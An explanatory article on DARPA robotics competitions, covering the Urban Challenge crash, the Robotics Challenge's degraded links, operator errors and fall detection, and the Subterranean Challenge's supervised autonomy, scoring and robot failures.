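Keeping strictly to lanes and getting into them quickly had served both teams well in qualifying. In one qualifying area, the robots had to merge into and turn across heavy two-way traffic between concrete barriers. MIT's team had rechecked its merging logic for safety before the first attempt, and as a result Talos waited for a 13-second gap in traffic, up from 8. It drove safely but completed only 7 laps in 24 minutes. For the second attempt, the team cut the gap to 9 seconds and let Talos plan its path while it waited. Talos then completed 10 laps in 12 minutes, almost three times the earlier rate.

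The shorter gap did not cause the crash, since Talos found no oncoming traffic to yield to. But Fletcher and colleagues report that both teams had also tuned their cars to get into the lane quickly for situations like this merging test, where a car that lingered between lanes could meet traffic head-on. The cars were still tuned this way at the crash site, even though the road there was one-way.

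Another qualifying area required robots to steer around parked cars. The stopped Skynet looked much like a parked car to Talos's sensors. Driving closely around a stationary car was correct in that test but dangerous at the junction, because Skynet was about to move.

Humans drove the traffic vehicles in qualifying, and human drivers compensate for what other vehicles do. DARPA's drivers could not make eye contact with a robot, so they watched its front wheels to judge where it would go. In the final, one chase driver mounted the kerb to get past a paused Skynet, although there was room to pass without doing so. Urmson also found that people quickly adapted to the robots. Because such drivers leave space when a robot behaves oddly, a robot can pass many tests among them without showing how it would cope with a nearby vehicle that left no space.

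Testing each car more thoroughly on its own would probably have exposed the lane-widening bug, but it could not have exposed the whole crash, which required one car to stop, reverse and creep forward near another that treated creeping vehicles as fixed. MIT's team considered simulating its software against a copy of itself but dropped the idea for lack of time. Leonard and colleagues later wrote that this simulation would have been useful. It might have revealed the problem with slow vehicles, because a copy of Talos also moves slowly when it pulls away, but it would not have reproduced the phantom obstacle Skynet detected or Skynet's reaction to it.

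Carnegie Mellon's preparation shows how much testing a single team could do. Its car, Boss, drove more than 3,000 kilometres autonomously in 16 months, and the team checked it against a playbook of over 250 driving situations. Long test drives uncovered a 2-millimetre gash in a cable that could cut all electrical power to the car. To avoid tuning Boss only to the playbook, the team also let people drive around it without a script. Urmson still considered the method insufficient for commercial cars.

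### Recovering alone or asking for help

Skynet made ten recoveries in six hours, or one every 36 minutes, so recovery was a routine part of its driving. The other finishers relied on it too. Whenever Talos stopped making progress, a timer relaxed its constraints step by step. After 10 seconds the car could pass a stationary vehicle, after 15 it could reverse, and after 30 it could drive over kerbs. If that did not help, it eventually dropped the lane limits, skipped a checkpoint and restarted almost all its software. On a steep gravel road in the final, Talos repeatedly mistook the crest of the slope for a kerb and stood still until the 30-second rule let it continue.

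The same rules could also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. In qualifying, DARPA blocked a road to test whether the robots would turn around. On its first attempt, Talos waited, relaxed its lane limits and drove around the barrier. On its second, it turned around but got stuck during a later turn, and its recovery software drove it over kerbs and behind DARPA's observation tent before officials intervened. A recovery routine has to relax the constraints that are wrong, but the car often cannot identify them.

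Boss tried bolder recovery manoeuvres after each failure, and if it had not moved a metre in five minutes, it drove to a partly random point nearby. Urmson calls this robustness a key element of the win, but recovery was slow. Boss might have asked a person for help three times in the final had the rules allowed it, and Urmson estimates that this would have saved about 15 minutes. The recovery software could also have been much simpler. However, the car would have to ask rarely enough that its autonomy was still useful.

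Robotaxi companies have since taken up the idea. At Waymo, remote staff answer requests for help from cars in confusing situations, while the onboard software keeps driving. This works as long as not too many cars request help at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from a person, and that a surge in these requests had delayed the answers. Miles driven without anyone at the wheel are therefore an incomplete measure of a robotaxi's autonomy unless the operator also reports how often its cars requested help and how long they waited for it.

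## The DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2013 to 2015

In DARPA's races for driverless vehicles, teams could not help once a run had started. Its next contest, the Robotics Challenge, let people direct the robots throughout, but only from out of sight and over a connection that DARPA deliberately degraded. DARPA wanted to improve supervised autonomy so that even non-experts could control a robot over a slow, delayed and intermittent link.

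DARPA designed the challenge with the Fukushima nuclear disaster of March 2011 in mind. In *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, a collection of papers mostly by the teams, Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma (2018) write that radiation made it hard for responders to assess the damage and that the robots they sent in achieved little. According to Robohub's *DARPA’s Robotics Challenge*, communication was the robots' worst problem at Fukushima, because heavy radiation shielding and power cuts interfered with it.

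### The Trials and the Finals

The Trials, held in Homestead, Florida, in December 2013, had eight tasks: driving a vehicle, crossing rough ground, clearing debris, opening doors, climbing a ladder, cutting through a wall, turning valves and attaching a hose. Teams had half an hour for each task and could reset their robots between tasks (Robohub, *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, 2015). Cables supplied power, and safety ropes caught robots that fell. DARPA degraded the link between robots and operators, but it kept working, and some teams used it to control their robots' movements directly. Of the sixteen teams that had qualified, thirteen scored points, four scored in the driving task, and three won more than half of the available points.

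For the Finals, in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015, DARPA removed the ropes, power cords and network cables. The winner of the Trials, a Japanese start-up called SCHAFT that Google had bought, withdrew beforehand. Twenty-three teams competed. Each had one hour to complete eight tasks in a row, worth a point each:

1. Drive a utility vehicle along a short course.
2. Get out of the vehicle.
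3. Open a door and go through it.
4. Turn a valve through a full circle.
5. Cut a hole in a sheet of drywall with a power tool.
6. Do a surprise task: pull a lever on the first day, or move a plug to another socket on the second.
7. Cross either a field of cinder blocks or a passage strewn with debris.
8. Climb four stairs.

Each team had a run on both days, and its better run counted. Several teams used Atlas, a Boston Dynamics humanoid that DARPA provided, while others brought their own designs.

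### How DARPA degraded the link

The operators worked in a garage on the other side of the fairground and could not watch the video broadcast. Once a robot had gone through the door, the always-on link carried only 9,600 bits per second. Operators also received one-second bursts at 300 megabits per second, but these could be up to 30 seconds apart, as Brad Templeton explains in Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA's Robotics Challenge* (2015). A full burst could carry more data than the slow link could in eight hours. Teams that depended on camera images therefore saw the scene as a series of snapshots and could no longer steer a hand continuously while watching it move.

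DARPA also dropped some data packets and delivered others out of order. It banned 5-gigahertz Wi-Fi at the venue so that only these artificial faults would disturb the link, but real faults occurred anyway. On the second day, the joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon (WPI-CMU) lost its link for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, where DARPA had scheduled full communication. Atkeson and colleagues, who were on that team, understood that Carnegie Mellon's other team, Tartan Rescue, also lost the link to its robot, CHIMP, several times that day, including while CHIMP was driving, and that CHIMP crashed the car.

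Software that stops a car when the link fails would have been easy to write, and the WPI-CMU team says the same of behaviours its robot could have started by itself. The teams had prepared for the outages they expected. Spenko and colleagues criticise DARPA's degradation of communications for being structured and predictable, and these two cases support them, because a robot that could work through scheduled outages could still be helpless in an unscheduled one.

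### Resets and the final ranking

Before the Finals, DARPA's programme manager, Gill Pratt, said that robots that fell would have to get up unaided, since nobody could go into a disaster zone to rescue them. He later softened this, and at the Finals a team could have people lift its robot for a ten-minute penalty. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* explains that the penalty roughly represented the time responders would need to send in a second robot. A team whose robot fell once lost a sixth of its hour but still had time to score most of the points.

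| Place | Team | Robot | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KAIST | DRC-Hubo, a humanoid that could kneel and roll on wheels | 8 |
| 2 | IHMC | Running Man, an Atlas | 8 |
| 3 | Tartan Rescue | CHIMP, four limbs with tracks | 8 |
| 4 | NimbRo Rescue | Momaro, four legs with wheels and two arms | 7 |
| 5 | RoboSimian | RoboSimian, four limbs and wheels | 7 |
| 6 | MIT | Helios, an Atlas | 7 |
| 7 | WPI-CMU | WARNER, an Atlas | 7 |

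Completion time broke ties on points. KAIST, from South Korea, took just under 45 minutes and won $2 million. IHMC, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, took 50 minutes 26 seconds.

Wheels and tracks helped on the flat floors and made the seventh task easier than DARPA had intended. The debris was so light that heavy robots pushed through it. KAIST's team complained to Robohub that it had prepared for the harder job of clearing the debris by hand.

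### What the operators and the software did

To turn the valve, the operators typically waited for a burst of data, looked at the new image and laser scan, and marked the valve on the screen. In many teams, the software then calculated the valve's position and size and inserted them into a stored plan. It also planned the walk, though on legged robots the operators could usually adjust individual footsteps in the plan. The software kept the robot balanced throughout. Atkeson and colleagues found that if all went well, the operators typically only had to locate the object.

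No robot was fully teleoperated, and none was fully autonomous even for a single task. Full autonomy on a task would have meant, for example, telling a robot to turn valve 204 anticlockwise and leaving it to find the valve on a map and choose a suitable method. Most teams' software had only one plan per task, because the teams knew in advance what the door handle, the vehicle and the valve would be like and had little reason to program for other kinds.

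The division of work between operator and robot varied with the task. WPI-CMU's operators could steer the car well despite the delay, but they had trouble controlling its speed by making the robot press the pedal, so the team wrote software that measured the speed from camera images and held it steady. For the surprise tasks, which it could not rehearse, the team relied more on direct teleoperation. Some robots could cut the hole in the drywall by themselves once an operator had shown them where.

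Teams also differed in how much they wanted software to do. In Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session*, MIT's leader, Russ Tedrake, says his team was strongly committed to autonomy. A person might click on a tool and the team's robot, Helios, would do the rest, although more frequent help might have been faster. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, Carnegie Mellon's Tony Stentz says the real advance was in people and robots each doing what they were good at.

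Spenko and colleagues call the autonomy at the Finals relatively modest and say that only simple actions, such as reaching for the valve, generally ran without direct operator intervention. They attribute this to the technical difficulty and to DARPA's rules, which set no limit on the number of operators and included few enough tasks that teams could practise them one by one. IHMC used four people. One operated the robot, a co-pilot read out a checklist based on mistakes from practice runs, and two others planned the run.

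Atkeson and colleagues add that only people who had practised for months could supervise the robots, and that even they made mistakes. DARPA had wanted to make control easier for non-experts, but the contest could not test this because each team could bring its best-trained operators.

### Observers in the control rooms

In a separate study, Yanco, Norton and colleagues (2015) observed eight of the 15 teams at the Trials, both in the control room and on the course. They compared each team's methods with its results and found that teams with more automation, fewer operators and better-combined sensor data tended to perform better.

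Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) studied the teams in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. They persuaded 20 of the 23 teams to let observers into their control rooms, and watched all 23 robots on the course. They divided each task into subtasks by how complex the movement was, recorded attempts, times and critical incidents, and correlated these results with how each team controlled its robot.

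Norton and colleagues concluded that teams did better when they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's, and when their displays combined data from several sensors and showed it from different points of view. At the Trials, for example, IHMC's Atlas could not turn its head sideways, so the team's software merged images from cameras on the robot's head and chest into one wide picture that let the operator look to the right.

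These are correlations among a small number of teams whose robots, budgets and practice time also differed. A team with enough programmers to build a good display probably had enough to write good walking software too. The Finals study is the stronger of the two because it covered most of the teams, whereas nearly half the teams at the Trials did not take part in the Trials study.

### Operator errors in all six top teams

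Each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a failed task, a reset or a long delay, according to the teams' own reports to Atkeson and colleagues. The researchers had entered the contest believing the robots were the problem. They came to think the operators were responsible for much of the good performance and many of the failures, and that improving how people control robots would be the cheapest way to get better results.

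The reports do not include an error rate per task or per hour. The researchers' own team finished seventh, just outside the group they describe. The team had based its strategy partly on the theory that its rivals would rush and make mistakes.

The first day for the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) shows how hard it can be to separate operator error from bad design. The team's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) explains that its Atlas robot had trouble stepping forward and down because its rear ankle could bend only so far. At that limit, the robot's weight shifted to the front edge of the foot and the software lost control of its balance. The team knew it could prevent this by changing several walking settings so that the robot leaned differently and stood taller. On the cinder blocks, the operators did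 not realise that one step needed these settings, and the robot fell backwards.

The operators chose the wrong settings, so one could count this as an operator error, but the software had a model of the ankle and could in principle have warned them or changed the settings itself. IHMC's robot had fallen at the Trials for a similar reason, because it too relied on people to remember one of its weaknesses. It had to squat to turn the valves, which pushed its knees to their limit, and the team forgot to make it stand up before walking.

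Atkeson and colleagues recommend controls with no typing, no check boxes and as few options as possible. They suggest that the best interface might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button. But they also found that operators wanted to control the robot at many levels, from choosing a task to moving a single joint, and to switch quickly between them. The surprise tasks required some of this detailed control. A simple interface prevents some mistakes but gives operators fewer ways to handle situations the programmers did not foresee.

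Even a well-practised team needed some luck to get through a whole run. IHMC reports that it succeeded in more than four out of five attempts at every task, in its laboratory and in practice at the venue. A team with an 80% chance of success at each of eight independent tasks would complete all eight without a failure in only about 17% of runs. At 95% per task, it would do so in only 66%. Resets allowed a team to continue after some failures, but good results on single tasks were still a poor guide to how it would perform over an hour-long run.

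### What the replica courses missed

The teams had practised on replica courses, but several reported that small differences at the venue caused trouble. KAIST had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. AIST-NEDO, a Japanese team, misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres, and its robot fell as it came off the rough terrain. CHIMP had trouble with variations in friction. WPI-CMU had to change several settings that had worked reliably on its replica, perhaps because the robot was running on its battery for the first time.

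Atkeson and colleagues had seen this before in Learning Locomotion, an earlier DARPA project on walking robots. Behaviours that worked perfectly in teams' laboratories failed or became erratic on a supposedly identical setup at DARPA's site. A replica reproduces only the details its builders thought to copy. They would copy the size of a cinder block, but they might not think to measure the drill bit or consider how the robot behaves on battery power.

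Some of the failures came from minor changes that DARPA made to the tasks at the last minute. Spenko and colleagues note that several teams blamed these changes, and take this as a sign of how narrowly those teams had prepared. A real disaster site would differ from any practice replica far more than the final course did. But a robot that fails because of a longer drill bit may still have sound software for walking and seeing, so one lost point shows little about how much of the system needs rebuilding.

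Replica courses also failed to expose some programming errors. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had bugs that caused falls or poor performance despite extensive testing in simulation and on real robots. IHMC was unusually careful, with automatic code tests and nightly builds. Yet after its robot fell on the stairs on the first day, the team used the log to find a bug in the stair-climbing code. IHMC also blames the fall on rushing as time ran out and on swaying that may have started with an earlier fall. The team fixed the bug overnight, practised the stairs again and completed all eight tasks the next day.

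Atkeson and colleagues doubt that more simulation, more automatic retesting or mathematical proofs about the code would have helped much. These methods depend on a model of the robot, and the researchers list many things their own models got wrong, including friction that changed with dirt and leaking oil, communication delays and slight bending of the limbs. They think more time with the real robot on the replica would have helped.

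IHMC drew a partly different conclusion in its later work with Atlas. When the robot failed, the team tried to recreate the failure in simulation. If they couldn't, they changed the simulation until it matched reality as closely as possible, then kept the case as a permanent test. IHMC also asked untrained people to operate some new features, because they would try things an expert would not. The two positions are compatible because simulation is a poor way to discover how the real world differs from the model, but it can be used to stop a known failure from returning.

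Hardware broke down too. WPI-CMU's Atlas ran for hours, or at most days, between failures, and its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. The team still planned to use the drill with two hands, because this was more reliable when both arms worked, but later called the plan wishful thinking. The forearm motors also overheated and shut down. KAIST, which won the Finals, and SCHAFT, which won the Trials, had both put a lot of work into managing heat.

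### Why CHIMP got up and the humanoids did not

Most humanoids at the Finals fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up on its own. According to Spenko and colleagues, people had to help the robots after every fall except one.

The exception was CHIMP, which weighed 443 pounds and usually stood or rolled on four limbs. Pratt had cited it as a robot for which falling was not a concern, because it would stay upright even without power. On the first day, it opened the door and left its arms stretched out in front. The floor inside sloped two or three degrees differently from the ground outside, and with its weight so far forward, CHIMP tipped over. After several failed attempts, it got back onto all fours and rolled on. It later slid back down the stairs. Popular Science's *Robots Walking, Robots Toppling, and other Photos from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* describes it pushing the whole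 platform forward before it climbed them. CHIMP was the only robot to score all eight points that day.

By getting up, CHIMP avoided a physical intervention and a ten-minute penalty. The recovery may not have been fully autonomous, since the operators could still direct the robot's limbs, but the robot had to be physically capable of the movement. Atkeson and colleagues explain that Atlas was too top-heavy and its arms too weak to get up reliably, especially from stairs or debris. They argue that designers have to plan for falls from the start.

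The rules gave teams little reason to design robots that could survive a fall. DARPA had required teams that joined after the Trials to show that their robots could get up from the ground, but not that they could survive the impact of a fall. KAIST's leader told Popular Science that the team never developed a way for its robot to get up and relied on caution instead. For a team with limited time, losing ten minutes after a fall was much easier than designing a robot that could survive one.

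Fear of damage also limited practice. At the rehearsal, where DARPA did not allow safety ropes, IHMC and WPI-CMU skipped most tasks because they thought a fall might wreck their robots. Some other teams had banned ropes early in development because they believed ropes made operators too cautious.

No robot steadied itself as a person might by holding the stair rail, putting a hand on a wall while crossing rough ground or gripping the door frame. IHMC avoided the rail because faulty wrist sensors and stiff joints made it hard to control how strongly the arms pushed. More generally, each new point of contact changes the equations that the software uses to keep the robot balanced, and the change itself can cause a jolt. Using a handrail therefore makes climbing harder to plan, although it is mechanically easier. Four teams did use such contact when getting out of the car. WPI-CMU's robot leaned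 on the car as much as possible and got out safely all four times it tried at the venue.

### How WPI-CMU detected a fall before it happened

WPI-CMU expected a fall to be disastrous and built its strategy around avoiding one. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes the team's software, which checked for early signs of imbalance, froze the robot when it found them and let the operator sort out the problem.

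The method uses a quantity called the capture point. A person who stumbles forward puts a foot down ahead of the body, far enough to stop the motion. The capture point is the place on the ground where the robot would need support in order to come to rest. It depends on where the robot's centre of mass is and how fast it is moving. In a simple model that treats the robot as a weight on top of a pole, it lies at

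x + v√(z/g)

where x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, v its horizontal speed, z its height and g the acceleration due to gravity.

This formula leaves out the outside force on a robot that is leaning on a wall or pulling at a door. The team's software compared the robot's actual movement with the movement its model predicted, and treated the difference as an outside force. A steady horizontal force F on a robot of mass m shifts the capture point by a further Fz/(mg), where z is the height of the robot's centre of mass. For a 150-kilogram robot with its centre of mass one metre up, drifting at 10 centimetres per second moves the capture point about 3 centimetres, and a steady push of 80 newtons moves it another 5.

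The robot can stay upright without taking a step as long as the corrected capture point remains within the area enclosed by its feet. The team defined a smaller safe region inside this area. If the point left the safe region while the robot was using its arms, the software cancelled all planned movements and held the robot's pose, with only balance control still running.

Simpler warning signs worked less well. The position of the centre of mass gave a warning too late because it does not account for speed, and the ordinary capture point does not account for outside forces. The centre of pressure, the point where the robot's weight presses on the ground, was noisy and raised too many false alarms.

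Freezing worked when the robot itself was causing the dangerous force, as the team assumed. Stopping usually helps a robot that is pushing itself over, but it might be the wrong response to a gust of wind or a shove from a person. Atkeson and colleagues argue that robotics researchers had spent too much effort on recovery from outside pushes, when most falls at the Finals came from the robots' own errors.

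On the second day, WARNER's right forearm failed just as it began to cut the drywall. The arm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the robot, and the operator moved it back to a safe posture. WARNER lost the point for cutting but went on to the next task. At the rehearsal, similar software had stopped the robot when it caught on the door frame.

Software did not catch every problem. On the first day, WARNER put a foot down at an angle across two cinder blocks instead of squarely on one. The operators noticed, stopped the robot and worked out how to free the foot. Predicting a fall is harder while the robot is walking, because the capture point moves a lot even when nothing is wrong.

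WARNER scored 14 of a possible 16 points over the two days. The team says it was the only one to attempt every task on both days without a fall or a reset. That is strong evidence that freezing and handing over can work, but it does not show how much the detector contributed, because the robot also moved slowly. WARNER could walk reliably at 0.8 seconds per step but took four, which allowed the operators to pause it at any moment. At that pace, it finished on the first day with only about 30 seconds of the hour left.

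### Did speed or too little autonomy cause the failures?

The two Carnegie Mellon teams disagreed about speed. CHIMP's operators had aimed for a fast time, and some people claimed that CHIMP would not have fallen if it had gone as slowly as WARNER. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot at the Finals fell because it was moving too fast to control, but they did find that haste caused problems for the operators.

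CHIMP's fall fits that distinction. Its arms were in the wrong place when the slope changed, which would have been dangerous even at a much lower speed. A less hurried operator might have pulled them in first, but that is speculation. IHMC provides better evidence. Its team named haste as one cause of the fall on the stairs, chose a slower approach for the second day and succeeded. However, the team also fixed the bug and changed its climbing method overnight, so the second run does not isolate the effect of slowing down.

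Another explanation, given in the Japanese press, was that Japan's robots did worse than expected because they had too little autonomy. Atkeson and colleagues asked teams how much autonomy they had used and found their approaches surprisingly similar, particularly among the top Atlas teams. If so, autonomy is unlikely to explain much of the difference in their scores. AIST-NEDO's robot fell because of an error in measuring the ground, which more autonomy would not have corrected without better measurement.

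It remains unclear whether all the teams had too little autonomy. They lost much of their time waiting for data, looking at it and deciding what to do next, and Templeton attributes most of the slow progress to this. More capable software would also have helped when the link failed unexpectedly, as CHIMP's crash in the car shows. But operators also rescued WARNER twice, and replacing them would have required software that could recognise a foot stuck across two blocks and free it. The Robotics Challenge had no runs without operators, whereas DARPA's later underground contest made it possible to compare missions with and without an operator.

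### Was the contest a bust?

About a month after the Finals, Erik Sofge wrote in Popular Science that they had been a failure. The winning robot took nearly 45 minutes to do tasks that Sofge thought a kindergartner could do in ten, and it stood still for much of that time. Robots fell constantly and stayed down until people lifted them.

Sofge also argued that DARPA had failed by its own standard. In 2012 the agency had announced that robots would climb an industrial ladder, break through a concrete panel, find a leaking pipe and close a valve near it, and replace a cooling pump. At the Finals the robots climbed four stairs, cut a small hole in drywall and turned the only valve on the course. The surprise task on the second day used a plug held in place by magnets instead of prongs. By Sofge's count, opening the door was the only task DARPA had not made easier.

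Templeton had already answered part of this criticism when responding to popular videos of falling robots. Eighteen months earlier, the robots had needed power cables, safety ropes and much more remote control. At the Finals they carried their own batteries, risked real falls and did eight tasks in an hour. Spenko and colleagues also consider it major progress that so many teams could field untethered robots able to do even some of the tasks.

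Scores from the two events cannot measure this progress because the tasks changed, much as miles could not measure it in the desert. Stairs replaced the ladder, the hose task was dropped, and wheeled robots could push the debris aside. But removing the ropes and cables made the contest harder regardless of the tasks, and robots that completed all eight tasks under those conditions had clearly improved.

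Sofge's doubts about whether the robots would be useful were better supported. Spenko and colleagues, who are much more positive about the contest, agree that a healthy adult could have finished the course in under ten minutes. They found that the robots generally could not exert much force and struggled on uneven ground. Atkeson and colleagues think that none of the robots could have coped with a site like Fukushima. The Finals therefore showed fairly accurately how far humanoids were from being ready for disaster work in 2015, though humanoids have improved greatly since, as the Beijing events of 2025 and 2026 showed.

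The contest succeeded as a test even where the robots failed, because it exposed forgotten settings, undetected bugs and the effect of a slightly different drill bit. Teams' own videos would probably have left these out. Sofge proposed another contest in which every robot has to fall. Teams could then no longer treat a fall as a ten-minute delay, and the organisers would learn which robots could get up.

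## The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, 2018 to 2021

DARPA had to degrade the link between robots and operators artificially at the Robotics Challenge. In its next contest, rock and distance caused much of the degradation. Teams sent groups of robots underground to search for objects that might matter to rescuers, such as a phone, a backpack or a mannequin representing a survivor, and to report their positions.

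The physical competition began with a Tunnel Circuit in August 2019. The Urban Circuit followed in February 2020, in a nuclear power plant that had never entered service. DARPA cancelled the cave event because of the pandemic. Eight teams competed in the final in September 2021 in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky, on a course that combined tunnels, urban structures and caves. A parallel virtual competition tested teams' software in simulation. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) put the programme's total cost at $82 million.

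### How the rules limited human help

DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) made teleoperation impractical without forbidding it. Only one operator per team, whom DARPA called the human supervisor, could see the maps and communicate with robots on the course. Four teammates could launch and repair robots in the staging area, but the rules barred them from viewing maps or detections. Radio contact failed as robots went deeper, so an operator using a joystick would eventually lose control of the robot.

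Coordinated Robotics had only four months to prepare for the Urban Circuit and teleoperated its robots by video. Kottege, Williams and colleagues (2023) report in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* that the operator could drive only one robot at a time, so the others served as parked radio relays.

Team members could not enter the course, so they could reset a robot only if it returned to the staging area on its own. DARPA did not limit the number of robots and told teams to expect to lose some.

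DARPA also kept the layout secret and changed it between runs. For the scored run, it added moving obstacles, including a hidden mechanism that closed an opening after a robot had passed through. Teams waiting to run had to stay away from teams that had finished.

However, the teams had some familiarity with the course. Each had two half-hour preliminary runs on the preceding days, and the rules discouraged but did not ban the use of prior knowledge. In both preliminary runs, a four-legged Spot robot belonging to CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency, fell on train tracks in the urban section. During the scored run, the operator gave the area leading to the tracks a low priority so that the Spot exploring the urban section would stay off them. The operator had learned this from the preliminary runs, and a rescue team would not have had an earlier visit to the site.

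During the run, operators mostly told robots which areas to explore. The operator of CERBERUS, an international team of universities and companies, assigned each robot a region and between 5 and 13 minutes to explore it. The robot then had to return to radio range with whatever it had found. CSIRO Data61's operator marked regions as high or low priority, and the robots divided the work by bidding for tasks. Both methods were supervised autonomy, but they required much less human input than the Robotics Challenge, where operators marked individual valves and adjusted footsteps.

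### Forty objects and 45 reports

The scored run lasted an hour. The course contained 40 objects of ten types, and a report earned one point if it named the right type and gave a position within 5 metres of the true one. DARPA's server responded within about a second. Each team could submit 45 reports, and reporting an object it had already scored counted toward that limit.

The cap mattered because the robots produced far more false detections than real ones. Kottege and colleagues counted 203 detections that CSIRO Data61's robots sent to the operator, of which 29 were genuine. If the team had forwarded detections in the order they arrived, about six of its 45 reports would have been genuine on average. Without a cap, it could have submitted all 203 and lost nothing.

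Someone therefore had to filter the detections, in practice the operator. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* that the software had to tolerate many false alarms to find enough objects in an unfamiliar place. The rule against guessing thus made teams more dependent on a person, although the contest was meant to reduce that dependence.

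The cap of 45 reports was less strict than it looks, because no team found much more than half of the objects. CERBERUS used all 45 reports to score 23 points. MARBLE, a team led by the University of Colorado, submitted 34 and scored 18. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) classifies only five of MARBLE's 16 failed reports as false detections. In the other 11, the object was real but the reported position was more than 5 metres off. Ten of those were for phones or cubes, whose radio signals reveal only a rough location. The server answered each report at once, so a team with reports left could adjust its estimate and try again.

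### The tie at 23 points

CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 both scored 23. MARBLE came third with 18, followed by Explorer with 17, CoSTAR with 13 and CTU-CRAS-NORLAB with 7. Coordinated Robotics and Robotika scored 2 each.

DARPA's first tie-break favoured the team that had scored its last point earlier. CERBERUS scored its last point with more than a minute left and CSIRO Data61 with 25 seconds left, so CERBERUS won the $2 million first prize and CSIRO Data61 received $1 million. This difference in timing was little evidence of which team had explored better. Kottege and colleagues, from CSIRO Data61, cite a later analysis of the final which found that their team had covered the most ground, made the most accurate map and had the highest proportion of successful reports. CSIRO Data61 had also won the preliminary round, in which CERBERUS came third.

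CERBERUS finished sixth of eleven teams in the Tunnel Circuit and fifth of ten in the Urban Circuit, according to *CERBERUS* (2022), the team's paper on those events. In one run before the final, a bug kept ordering a robot to return to base, and the operator eventually gave up on autonomous exploration and set every waypoint by hand. The team then tested intensively for the final. It reports 86 days of field tests between 2018 and 2021 at 15 sites in four countries, and it changed sites regularly to avoid tuning the robots to one place. The afternoon before the scored run, it chose not to install some last-minute software improvements because it could not test them properly.

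### Which robots failed and how the teams continued

CSIRO Data61 had only one working ground robot for the last 20 minutes. It had started with four: two tracked robots called Rat and Bear, each carrying a drone, and two Spots called Bluey and Bingo.

1. **Bingo** fell after 22 minutes in a large cavern at the end of the cave section, out of radio contact.
2. **Rat** made an unsafe turn over a mine rail after about 28 minutes, and one of its tracks came off.
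3. **Bluey** disappeared from contact, climbed stairs to a subway platform, went down the other side and briefly connected with Bingo. It came back into range after about 30 minutes with part of Bingo's data, which told the operator where the cavern was and that Bingo had probably fallen. The operator sent Bluey to the cavern, and it fell after about 40 minutes.
4. **Bear** kept working, but with a drone on its back it was too tall for the low cave passage. A moving obstacle had closed one alternative route, and Rat was blocking the other.

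The operator drove Bear to a small cavern and launched the drone there only so that Bear would no longer have to carry it. He then steered Bear through the cave, dropping radio relays along the way. In the final minutes Bear made contact with Bluey, and the last scoring detection reached the base.

This rescue was possible because the robots shared their data. Each ground robot kept a copy of the common map and could take over a search that another had not finished. When a robot fell, the team lost only the data that robot had not yet shared and anything it might have found later. In the Robotics Challenge, by contrast, a fall stopped a team's run until the robot was upright again.

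CERBERUS used four-legged robots called ANYmals, and a recovery behaviour trapped one of them. ANYmal 1 was walking to a new area when one of DARPA's moving obstacles blocked its path. After some time without progress, its software started sending it back the way it had come, but the obstacle blocked that way too. Only the operator could cancel the return, and the robot was out of radio range. Without the operator knowing, ANYmal 1 stayed there for the rest of the run, still functioning.

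The same thing happened to ANYmal 4 in the urban section, but it was within radio range, so the operator cancelled the order and set it exploring again. Both failures came from assuming that a path the robot had already walked would stay open, and radio contact determined whether the team lost the robot. A time limit on backtracking might have freed ANYmal 1 as well.

ANYmal 1 was active for less than a third of its time on the course, but it scored eight of the team's 23 points. ANYmal 2 also scored eight, though it was active for more than twice as long, and ANYmal 3 scored only one. How long a robot survived was therefore a poor predictor of how many points it scored. The team's drone scored none. After launch, it flew to the top of the staging area because the operator could not mark that space as off limits, and a safety pilot landed it.

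MARBLE lost two of its four robots within three minutes of each other. A wheeled robot had a hardware failure after almost 37 minutes. The team thinks better vibration protection for the robot's computer might have prevented it. A Spot then slipped on a slick rock and fell, and the team had no manoeuvre for righting it. CoSTAR, a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, could not deploy its robots as planned in the scored run. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), the team's own account, attributes this to unexpected failures in the robots' built-in locomotion systems, not to the team's autonomy hardware.

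Operators could also fail, mostly from overload, whereas in 2015 they had forgotten settings or rushed. CERBERUS had set its carbon dioxide alarm at 1,500 parts per million, half the level DARPA specified, hoping to detect leaks from farther away, so ANYmal 4 sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The operator had to work through them while directing the other robots, and the team scored nothing between minutes 15 and 33. He also had to wait several seconds for data each time he switched robots. The ANYmals could carry eight radio relays between them, but he found time to place only three.

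### MARBLE's two interventions

MARBLE designed its robots to explore without help and describes them as highly autonomous. During the 60-minute run, its operator took manual control of a robot on the course five times, for 18 minutes in total. Two of these interventions, which together lasted 14 minutes, led to eight of the team's 18 points.

After three minutes, the operator steered a Spot into a narrow cave corridor. The robot took four minutes to get through it and reached a small cavern, which earned the team two points. Biggie and Heckman, in *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that the software had avoided the corridor because a robot was more likely to get stuck there, but the operator judged the risk worth taking.

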